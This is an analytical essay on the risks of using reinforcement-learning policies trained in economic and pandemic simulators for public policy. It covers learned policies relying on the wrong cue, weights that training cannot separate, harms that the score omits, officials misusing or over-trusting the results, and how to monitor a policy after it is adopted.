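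The mathematics behind this is simple. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that following the wrong cue costs nothing except in a share $\alpha$ of the training worlds. The average loss is then at most $\alpha$. If training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, it may settle on the wrong cue whenever

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

So delaying the vaccine in one out of a hundred simulated pandemics might not be enough to stop the pandemic policy from relying on the date.

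Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a training method that searches for mazes where the current policy has the highest regret and trains on those more often. In the corner task, it prevented the failure even when the cues separated in only 1% of mazes. But in a more complicated task with keys and chests, poor estimates of regret made one version do worse than ordinary training. The search also can't find worlds in which the cues separate if the designers have ruled them out.

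Reading a policy can reveal that it relies on the wrong cue if the policy is simple enough. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a decision tree that consistently solved a task where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. Inspecting the tree immediately showed that it had not captured the task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a tree retrained with random positions solved the changed versions and remained readable.

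The pandemic policy is also readable, but two of its inputs are always proportional because the simulator sets deaths at 2% of the recovered group. Only their combined effect on a score influences the reward, so training does not identify their weights separately. The table shows three possible pairs of weights for a strict stringency level, relative to a lenient one, when 10% of the population has recovered.

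| Weight per point recovered | Weight per point dead | Contribution to score, 2% death rate | Contribution to score, 4% death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.10 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.20 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

All three policies behave identically in training. In a pandemic twice as deadly, the first ignores the extra deaths, the second becomes stricter and the third becomes more lenient. Training could plausibly produce the third. If developers standardise the inputs and start both weights at zero, plain gradient training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the two inputs share the effect equally. A higher death count then pushes the policy towards relaxing restrictions, because deaths accompanied recoveries in the simulator.

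Anyone with the weights of a particular policy can do this calculation if they think to ask what happens when the death rate changes. The published averages over ten runs are less reliable for this purpose, because each run may have divided the effect differently. The team's robustness test couldn't reveal the problem because it kept the death rate at 2%, but running each frozen policy at a 4% rate would reveal it.

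Even the exact weights don't help distinguish the two cues when they share a single input. In the simulator, the number of vaccinated people is also the number with immunity from vaccines. The policy has no separate input for immunity, so when vaccinated people start catching the virus, it can respond only to the rise in infections. Counting infections among vaccinated people would reveal the difference between vaccination and immunity. Developers would then have to add a measure of immunity as an input, build waning immunity into the simulator and retrain the policy.

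### People and values that the score omits

The simulator treats everyone within a state alike because, as Trott and colleagues explain, data on how the measures affected different groups were not readily available. A policy could therefore place most of the burden on a small part of the population without lowering its score.

Suppose restrictions reduce a state's output by 6%. In one version, everybody loses 6% of their income. In another, four fifths of residents lose 1% and the remaining fifth lose 26%. Total output is the same in both, so the simulator gives them the same economic index. The index falls faster as output shrinks because the team reasoned that losses hurt more when output is already low. Applying its formula, $2 - 1/x$, to each person's income instead of the state's total gives an average loss of 0.064 in the first version and 0.078 in the second. By that reasoning, the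 unequal version is about 23% worse.

The available actions are limited in a similar way. A state chooses one overall stringency level, so the policy cannot learn to protect care homes while leaving schools open. Two packages of measures with the same stringency level count as the same action, even if one closes schools and the other closes bars. The score does not penalize lost schooling separately.

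Trott and colleagues name other goals that social welfare could include, such as keeping intensive-care beds free, preventing business failures and reducing inequality. Robustness tests don't make up for these omissions, because they measure changes in the same incomplete score. Readers can't detect unequal treatment of young and old residents from the weights if age is not among the inputs.

Analysts could look for such effects by recording outcomes separately for each group, but only if the simulator is detailed enough to produce them. If it isn't, outside review is more realistic. Teachers, small employers and disability organisations could point out harms that the designers had not thought to measure. A government that adopted the policy would also need to publish deaths, job losses and school attendance by group, since a good national average could hide serious harm to some groups.

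### How officials might use the result

Even an accurate policy could do harm if officials misused it or trusted it too much. Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy that assessed the pandemic project, was particularly concerned that officials would rely too heavily on recommendations that involve a moral trade-off between the economy and public health. According to the assessment, as Salesforce published it, officials could misuse the simulation without running it, by taking its findings from press coverage.

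The consultants considered errors in both directions. An official could cite a simulation to justify looser measures, which might lead to more deaths, or stricter ones, which might eliminate jobs and restrict freedom of movement and assembly. The consultants expected job losses to be especially harmful without financial support. This warning applies directly to the learned policies, which combined stricter measures at the start of the pandemic with almost no subsidies.

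Officials could easily tune a simulation to justify a decision, which is another risk on the consultants' list. For example, quadrupling the federal odds-weight on health changed the recommendation from almost no subsidies to trillions of dollars' worth. An official who favoured either approach could choose the matching priority and present the result as optimal. The policy's weights would be equally readable in both cases, and the policy might well beat the historical measures across a range of perturbations. Passing both checks would then make the official's earlier choice look scientifically justified.

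Checking whether officials picked an unusually convenient result from many attempts requires a record of how they reached it. A government could publish its priorities, simulator and planned tests before training begins. An independent team could then rerun the training and report how the recommendation changes under other reasonable settings.

Such a review depends on access to the code. Salesforce's conditions for access may discourage critical outsiders as well as misuse. Its simulation card helps a reviewer judge the simulator but cannot show whether a later user tried fifty settings and reported only one.

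The assessment identifies possible risks but does not measure how often officials would over-rely on a learned policy. An experiment could measure this by giving officials a recommendation with a hidden flaw, and also giving some of them the policy's weights and a chart of its robustness. If those officials accepted the flawed recommendation more often than the others, the explanations would be increasing trust without improving judgement.

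### Has any government adopted such a policy?

No government appears to have adopted a public policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, although the evidence is indirect. In 2021, Trott and colleagues wrote that real-world policymaking had not broadly adopted machine learning methods. Rawat's survey of March 2026 discusses the design of public policy alongside macroeconomic models, but its chapter on use in the field covers areas such as recommendations, auctions, marketplaces, inventory and physical systems. This does not rule out a small or unpublished government trial, but a government that let a learned policy set its restrictions or taxes would be hard to overlook.

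There is more experience with reinforcement learning in health care and other services that interact with people. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares these services with Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game in which a learned policy defeated champion human drivers. That policy was trained entirely in simulation and raced without further learning. It succeeded partly because the simulator was highly accurate and the task hardly changed from race to race.

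Gazi and colleagues explain that neither condition holds for many services designed to influence human behaviour. A health app that sends prompts to exercise can learn only from a limited number of messages, because annoyed users may delete it. People's needs and the technology also change within a few years. The researchers therefore recommend repeated cycles in which developers deploy a system, analyse the results under human oversight, and revise it before deploying it again.

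A government could begin more cautiously by using the policy only for advice. Officials would record its recommendations every day but continue to make their own decisions. They could then spot implausible recommendations and check whether the simulator's forecasts were accurate, without exposing anyone to the policy's mistakes. A staged trial would still have to follow to show what happens when people live under the policy.

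Officials would need to decide in advance how large a forecast error would suspend the policy and, after adoption, compare forecasts with actual infections, employment and compliance. This monitoring would probably have detected a variant like Delta within weeks, when infections rose although the simulator predicted a fall, but it can still be too slow to prevent harm. If infections double every four days and tighter restrictions take 29 days to work, as the simulator assumes, infections could double seven times after officials respond.
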